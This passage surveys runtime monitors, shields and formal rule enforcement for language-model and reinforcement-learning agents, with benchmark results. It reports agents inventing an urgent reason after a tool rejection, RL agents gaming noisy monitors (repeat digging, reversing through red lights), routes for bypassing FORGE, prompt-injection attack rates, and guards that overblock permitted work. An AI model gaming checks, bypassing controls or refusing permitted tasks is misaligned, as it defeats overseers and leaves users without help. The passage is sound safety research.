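To check a call, ContrAgent updates the part of the formula that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, and blocks the call if that part becomes false. The time per check doesn't grow with the length of the trace, and the median in customer-service tests was about 0.1 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not detect a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Agent-C's solver can catch such cases earlier because it looks for a complete compliant trace, but this search takes more computation.

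Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks from SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains. Some of the tasks ask for things the rules permit, and others for things they forbid:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
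| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals stayed at 98% under ContrAgent but fell to 45% with instructions alone. Task completion under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a model better at completing tasks. The test favours ContrAgent somewhat, because the researchers built its contracts from the same published procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring.

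In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a system that uses Datalog, a rule language with variables originally designed for databases. FORGE keeps a graph of which earlier events could have influenced each action, instead of a single sequence of events. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email could depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file, however many steps lie in between. According to Xiao and colleagues, FORGE's policies can require that an event happen before an action, but not after it. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on models somewhat newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from 2025.

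On an updated version of τ-bench, with four attempts per task, success rates changed as follows:

| Model | Airline without FORGE | Airline with FORGE | Shop without FORGE | Shop with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

The largest gain was for GPT-5.2 on airline tasks, where the share it completed in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%. FORGE made almost no difference to Gemini. The median check took less than a millisecond.

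FORGE interfered more with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, a policy that tracks where values came from reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events correctly. An agent can bypass the policy, for example, by opening a network connection through a route FORGE doesn't cover.

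Xiao and colleagues describe ProbGuard as a system that learns a model of the agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future violation and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold. It resembles the shields that limit the probability of a violation, and it also depends on an accurate model.

### Blocked agents that stop making progress

A blocked language-model agent can usually write a message or hand the task to a person, so it rarely has to break a rule. Dead ends are more likely to appear as unfinished tasks. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also stall when a permitted action exists but they don't find it.

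In one task, a user asks for a short business-class flight. The travel policy requires economy class unless the user has an urgent reason, and this user has none. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without any booking. Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected the request. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because it incorrectly required the user's confirmation even for lookups.

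MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, adapts shields from reinforcement learning to address this. It turns the policy into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the outcome. Each position records what the rules still require. An algorithm marks which calls at each position are unsafe and which make progress towards completing the task. When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, such as the same booking in economy class. If the agent tries to finish while a duty remains, MENTOR blocks the attempt and reports the duty. Unlike an "after" rule in Agent-C, a duty to book a flight can require the tool to confirm that the booking succeeded.

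MENTOR handles variables by applying a separate copy of each rule to every customer, route or other item that comes up. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago therefore doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

With open-weight models, MENTOR can also change the probabilities of the next token. It gives zero probability to tokens that lead only to unsafe tools, adds a bonus to those that lead to progress, and rescales the result. Suppose each tool name is a single token, and a model gives 90% to an unsafe booking, 6% to the required distance check and 4% to another safe call. With the bonus of 0.5 used in the experiments, the probability of the distance check rises to (0.06 + 0.5)/(0.06 + 0.5 + 0.04), or about 93%. Setting the unsafe tokens to zero is an action mask, and the bonus also steers the agent among safe actions.

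Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on four sets of 43 to 57 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all five attempts succeeded. With written suggestions alone, GPT-5.4 mini's share of solved tasks rose from 21–62% to 40–77%, depending on the set, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. The small model Llama 3.1 8B sometimes didn't follow the suggestions, and changing its token probabilities worked better. They didn't compare MENTOR with Agent-C, whose code they describe as unreleased.

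### Differences from reinforcement learning

An agent that trains under a mask can learn the best policy the mask allows, but a language model has usually finished training before anyone writes the rules for its job, so it has to adjust during the task by reading error messages. This is like adding a shield after training, which gave worse results than training with one in experiments by Brorholt and colleagues.

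*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses to rule violations on seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The first blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five models, most of all for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. The second ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the seven models did worst under this response, even compared with no enforcement, because agents couldn't recover from their mistakes. Only the second response is strict, so warnings can improve compliance but don't guarantee it.

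Developers with access to the model can still use rules to train it. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen3 model with a reward based mainly on the weighted share of rules it satisfied. On types of task it hadn't seen in training, its compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and its share of correct answers by 38. As with other reward methods, the trained model can still break the rules.

The other main difference is that there is usually no model of the environment. A shield for the water tank relies on limits to how fast water can flow in and out. Nobody has a comparable model of what customers will say or what every tool will return. Agent-C therefore permits a call if at least one sequence of later calls and outputs could satisfy the rules. This is enough for the authentication rule, because the agent can always decline to open an order.

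Agent-C can permit a call that creates a duty the agent may be unable to fulfil. Suppose every refund requires a receipt afterwards, and the agent may send a receipt only after a successful address check. Agent-C would permit the refund first, since the address check could still succeed. If the check then failed, the agent would have paid the refund but couldn't send the receipt. A shield that accounted for failed checks would require the address check before the refund.

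MENTOR's game includes the possible outcomes of each tool. A strict shield would have to guarantee compliance whatever the outcome, which is impossible when a booking tool might reject every request. Anand and colleagues instead count a call as safe if a complete compliant trace is still possible after it. If the tool never accepts a booking, the duty stays open and the agent can't finish. In most of their tests, MENTOR therefore stopped refusing after 25 calls and let the agent end the task with the duty unfulfilled.

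## Where the propositions and the rules come from

The proofs about monitors, masks and shields assume that the labelling function assigns the correct propositions and that the formula expresses the intended rule. If either assumption is false, the agent can do the harm the rule was meant to prevent even when every component works as designed.

### One missed event

The clinic rule, read → (¬logout S login), needs one stored bit. Suppose a logout message gets lost on its way to the monitor. For comparison, suppose a second mask uses a state-only rule that lets the assistant read only if the clinic's computer reports that a session is open. The computer sends a report at every step, and one of them is wrong. The assistant tries to read a record at steps 1 and 4.

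| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | login | read | logout | none | read | none | login |
| What the monitor receives | login | read | none | none | read | none | login |
| Correct value of ¬logout S login | true | true | false | false | false | false | true |
| Monitor's value | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| Reports of an open session | true | true | true | false | false | false | true |

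The state-only mask is wrong at step 2 but right again from step 3, so it blocks the reading at step 4. The monitor permits the reading because it receives nothing that could correct its bit. If nobody had logged in for 200 steps, the bit would have stayed wrong throughout. A missed login instead makes the mask block every reading in that session.

Memory can also multiply errors. Suppose the labelling function reports a false login at one step in 1,000, and nobody is logged in for 50 steps. A state-only rule with the same error rate gives a wrong verdict at 0.1% of these steps. The monitor stores each false login, so its bit is wrong at the k-th step with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ. This probability reaches 4.9% at the 50th step and averages 2.5% over all 50, which is 25 times the state-only rule's error rate.

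How long an error lasts depends on the formula. If a formula looks back over three readings, the error disappears when the last three are correct. If it uses "once", the error may be permanent. For example, if the party robot's mask wrongly registers that a guest has had a drink, that guest gets nothing for the rest of the party. If the current fact is still on record, the monitor can look it up instead of relying on memory, as Agent-C does when it reads the database before a call.

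### When the monitor knows that it missed something

A monitor can detect some gaps in its observations. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes programs with real-time deadlines that sometimes switch their monitor off to save computing time. Because these gaps are known, the monitor can use a third truth value, "unknown". *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a monitor that outputs "?" when an event is lost and continues with the events that follow.

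For the clinic rule, a gap leaves the truth of the "since" formula unknown until the next login or logout, and a cautious mask forbids reading until then. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) also allows for messages that arrive late and fill a gap. This helps an assistant that can wait, but a late message can't prevent an action the agent has already taken.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a shield for agents that can't fully observe their environment. The shield keeps a list of all the states the environment could be in, given the agent's actions and observations. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, a single policy would still be safe from every state on the updated list. The policy has to work for all of them because the agent can't tell them apart.

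The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. For a pure safety rule, the model may include transitions that never occur, but if the agent must also reach a goal, the set of possible transitions has to be exact. Carr and colleagues also tested agents that received the list without the shield, and these agents still made unsafe choices. The list describes the past and present, but safety also depends on where an action could lead.

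This method fails when almost any misreading is possible. If an image classifier can mistake any state for any other, even once in a million pictures, no state ever leaves the list, and the shield may have to block nearly every action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) make this criticism in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* and use probabilities instead.

### Probabilities for uncertain labels

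Treating repeated observations as independent can produce badly wrong probabilities. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot but can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. The robot gives one cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If its monitor treats each dig there as independent evidence, the estimated probability that the robot has gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30% because the cell contains the same metal every time.

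Agents exploited this in the tests. In the gold task, they kept digging in one cell. In a cleaning task, they often stayed in the hall and never entered the kitchen, waiting until the monitor registered it as clean. Other agents, whose monitor stored only the likeliest label, often reversed through red lights in a driving task, because their forward-facing camera then couldn't see the light.

Li and colleagues got the best results by training a neural network to estimate the monitor's state directly from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors tend to occur together. Agents with this network did about as well as agents with perfect labels. In the three larger tasks, the network learned from 2,000 episodes for which somebody had to supply the correct labels and monitor states. Li and colleagues warn that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the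 data. This is a serious weakness for a safety rule, because violations are usually rare.

Scarbro and Mangal provide a guarantee, assuming that the designer knows how the environment changes. They use labelled examples to measure how often the perception system gives each reading in each state, and turn each measured rate into a range, as in robust shielding. The shield then tracks a range of probabilities for each state.

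One of their worked examples fits the clinic. Suppose the shield puts the probability that somebody is logged in at between 40% and 60%. A detector now reports an open session. It does so with probability 70–90% if somebody is logged in and 20–40% if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and at most

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%.

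The shield uses the lower figure. It permits the reading if the designer requires 50% certainty and blocks it if the designer requires 60%.

If the true error rates lie within the ranges, every permitted action is safe with at least the required probability, over a limited number of steps. The designer chooses how confident to be that all the ranges are correct. The model treats readings as independent once the true state is known. If glare makes a camera give the same wrong reading ten times in a row, the shield counts it as ten separate pieces of evidence. A designer who anticipated glare could make it part of the state. The method with the proof was too slow for the largest test models. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs, has no such proof.

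*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a classifier that returns a set of candidate states, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. After each permitted action, there is very probably a safe way to continue, but the agent can still reach a point where no action is permitted. Scarbro and Mangal object that the classifier's guarantee may fail if the agent visits states in different proportions from those in the data. Their method avoids this by measuring errors separately for each state.

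A designer can also write the rule about the agent's estimate from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) uses formulas whose propositions are statements like "the probability of being in the unsafe area is below 10%". The agent can check such a rule exactly, because it has access to its own estimate. But it can satisfy the rule while in the unsafe area, and this may happen often if its estimates are badly wrong.

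### Delayed observations

Even correct information may arrive late. The car near the cliff needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose its sensor readings arrive one second late, and the latest one puts it 60 metres from the edge at that speed. If the car has been coasting since then, it is now 40 metres from the edge and has to brake immediately. If it has been braking, it is 42.5 metres away at 15 metres per second and needs only 22.5 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres to spare.

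The report is the same in both cases, but the correct verdict differs. Delay makes even a state-only rule depend on history, because the shield has to store the actions whose effects it hasn't observed yet. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes shields with this memory. It solves the safety game for a delay of one step, discards the positions already lost, and repeats this for longer delays. The shield is safe as long as the real delay never exceeds the one it was built for.

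They tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, in half-second steps. At an intersection, the shields prevented collisions in every test, but with longer delays they made the car brake earlier and for longer. The shields also switched on and off more often, because they responded to possible moves that the other car didn't make. Computing a shield for an encounter with a pedestrian took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. In the pedestrian scenario, rounding errors in the model occasionally left the car with no permitted action, although the car never broke the rule.

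### One sentence, two formulas

The rule itself can also be wrong. The shop policy in τ-bench tells the agent to confirm the user's identity before proceeding with any task. This could mean that one confirmation covers the whole conversation:

task → once identify

It could also mean that every task needs its own confirmation:

task → ⊖(¬task S identify)

The two formulas disagree on a trace of three steps:

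| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions true | identify | task | task |
| One confirmation per conversation | true | true | true |
| One confirmation per task | true | true | false |

The first reading is probably right for a shop, but the second might be right for a bank, where somebody else might pick up the customer's phone between two transfers. The sentence allows both readings, and no proof about the monitor can show which one is right.

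Experts also make mistakes when they translate sentences into formulas. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about lithium, which releases flammable hydrogen when it touches water. The rule, as written in words, is that containers of lithium and containers of water-based substances must be put in different trucks within 20 steps, with 80% certainty. The formula uses "always" for the 20 steps, so workers who separate the containers at step 5 satisfy the sentence as most people would read it, but not the formula.

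The formula is also too lenient in another way. Under the paper's definitions, the condition only has to hold for some choice of containers, so the formula can still be true if one container of water is in a different truck from the lithium but another is right beside the lithium. A reader who knows what the formula is supposed to mean can easily miss both problems.

### Rules learned from examples

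Rens and colleagues want to spare experts from writing formulas. The expert marks each state in a set as dangerous if the system is likely to get into a dangerous situation from there within a given number of steps, and as safe otherwise. A program then generates candidate formulas and looks for one that is true in all the safe states and false in all the dangerous ones. It needs a model of the environment to check each candidate.

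The program searches only simple formulas, which state that a combination of facts will occur or persist within the time limit. It can't learn a rule that uses "since". Rens and colleagues tested it on one artificial domain.

Examples also don't determine what a rule requires in cases they don't cover. If no example contains a second task in the same conversation, both formulas for the shop policy fit the examples equally well. A learner that prefers short formulas will choose "once", even if whoever wrote the policy meant the other one. An expert could resolve this by labelling the three-step trace in the table.

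Real examples may also contain labelling errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents a program that learns a reward machine from uncertain labels. The program looks for an automaton that explains as many of the more certain histories as possible, and the agent keeps training as the automaton improves. The resulting agents did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines. This shows that an automaton learned from noisy data can be good enough for an agent to earn rewards, which is a lower standard than preventing every violation.

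### Rules translated by language models

Most organizations already have their policies in ordinary language, so the easiest way to get formal rules is to have a language model translate them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the text of the shop policy. With these rules, Qwen3-8B had 100% conformance and completed 42.11% of the ordinary shop tasks, the same as with handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include extra checks.

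The identical completion rate is good evidence that the extra checks did little harm in these tasks. The conformance figure is informative only if the scoring rules were written independently. The test also covered only one policy and one agent model, and it left out the adversarial tasks, where a loophole would matter most.

Xiao and colleagues divide the translation into smaller steps. A language model first turns each sentence into a formula with placeholders. An ordinary program then replaces the placeholders with propositions from a fixed list, such as "this tool is called" or "this amount is at most $42". The system translates the formula back into English so that a person can check it. This should catch gross errors, but the two formulas for the shop policy could both be translated as the same sentence, "every task must follow an identification". A reviewer would notice the difference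 more easily by looking at a short trace that one formula permits and the other forbids.

Xiao and colleagues tested rules that people had inspected. On recorded customer-service runs by 23 models, these rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for any model. The share of unsafe runs they caught ranged from 55% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether fully automatic translation is correct.

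### Exceptions, conflicts and broken duties

Some policies are hard to formalize even when everyone agrees on what they mean. An LTL formula describes which traces comply with a rule, but it cannot state that something is obligatory. This matters most when an agent has already broken a rule. Neufeld and colleagues give their merchant two norms. It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. Philosophers call the second norm a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after the agent has violated another duty.

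In LTL, the obvious formula for both norms is

G ¬danger ∧ G((danger ∧ attack) → unload).

If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the second part is automatically true, so the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬danger. Once the merchant has entered one, the formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so an agent that aims only to satisfy this formula then has no reason to hand over its goods.

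A restraining bolt avoids this problem because each norm has its own automaton and its own fine. Neufeld and colleagues build on A. R. Anderson's 1958 proposal to define an obligation as something whose violation brings a sanction. The fine is 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods, so the merchant is fined nothing for staying out, 5 for entering and handing over the goods, and 125 for entering and fighting. When the only route led through a dangerous area, the trained merchant entered it, handed over its goods, and then avoided a second dangerous area.

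This works only if the automaton restarts after each violation. Otherwise it stays in its violation state, the merchant incurs the fine whatever it does, and entering the second area adds no further fine.

Separate automata are also useful without fines. A mask that evaluates the two norms independently can still forbid fighting after the merchant has entered a dangerous area, so much of the difficulty comes from joining the norms into one formula.

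Exceptions are easier to express but inconvenient to maintain. "Don't cut wood, unless you are carrying none" is a simple LTL rule if the designer knows the exception from the start, but each new exception requires rewriting the old formula. Neufeld and colleagues instead keep the fine of 100 for cutting wood and add a reward of 100 for cutting it while carrying none. The two cancel out, and the trained merchant cut wood exactly once. Anyone who changes the fine or the reward has to change the other to match.

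Duties can also conflict. Suppose the clinic must send an unconscious patient's records to a specialist within an hour, but may never send records without the patient's consent. A mask can forbid sending the records, but the deadline will then pass. Somebody has to decide which duty is more important. Neufeld and colleagues' later method calculates the fines, but people must still rank the duties.

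Software can find some conflicts in advance. Xiao and colleagues' program checks whether all the rules in a library can be true together and, if they can't, lists the smallest sets that contradict each other. But it checks only the formulas. The rules for the 7-litre water tank would pass because some sequence of water levels and valve settings satisfies them. Detecting their conflict requires a model of how fast the water can flow.

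### Harms without a definition or a sensor

Xiao and colleagues defend narrow rules on the grounds that an agent can affect the outside world only through its tools. A program can check without judgement whether the agent called a tool, in what order, with what amount and with whose permission. They tested this on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. Rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks caught 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. The score that combines these two figures was 91.8% for the rules, 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. A more elaborate language-model judge scored higher than the rules.

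The opposing argument is that many serious harms leave no such record. An assistant can manipulate a customer, humiliate a patient or give subtly biased advice without calling any tool. People also disagree about what counts as manipulation, so no single proposition would satisfy everyone. Xiao and colleagues' results support part of this argument. The unsafe runs that their rules missed in R-Judge depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that got past the rules involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only made the agent give the attacker's answer in its reply. Xiao and colleagues accept that such harms need a separate check of the content.

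Another language model could do that check by reading each reply and supplying a proposition such as *misleading*. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without special training, labelled scenes in their driving task almost as well as a model trained for it. But unlike the colour of a traffic light, whether a reply is misleading often has no agreed answer. Small error rates can also add up. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and a rule ends the conversation at the first flag, 26% of harmless 30-reply conversations will end early. An attacker who finds a wording that the model misses can keep using it.

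A designer can also replace a vague prohibition with a narrower rule. For example, a bank could forbid its assistant from offering a loan once a customer has mentioned missed payments in the conversation. This rule is much easier to check than "don't exploit customers in financial trouble", and it would prevent some harm. But it would also block a cheaper loan that could have helped the customer, and it would not protect customers who are too embarrassed to mention their missed payments.
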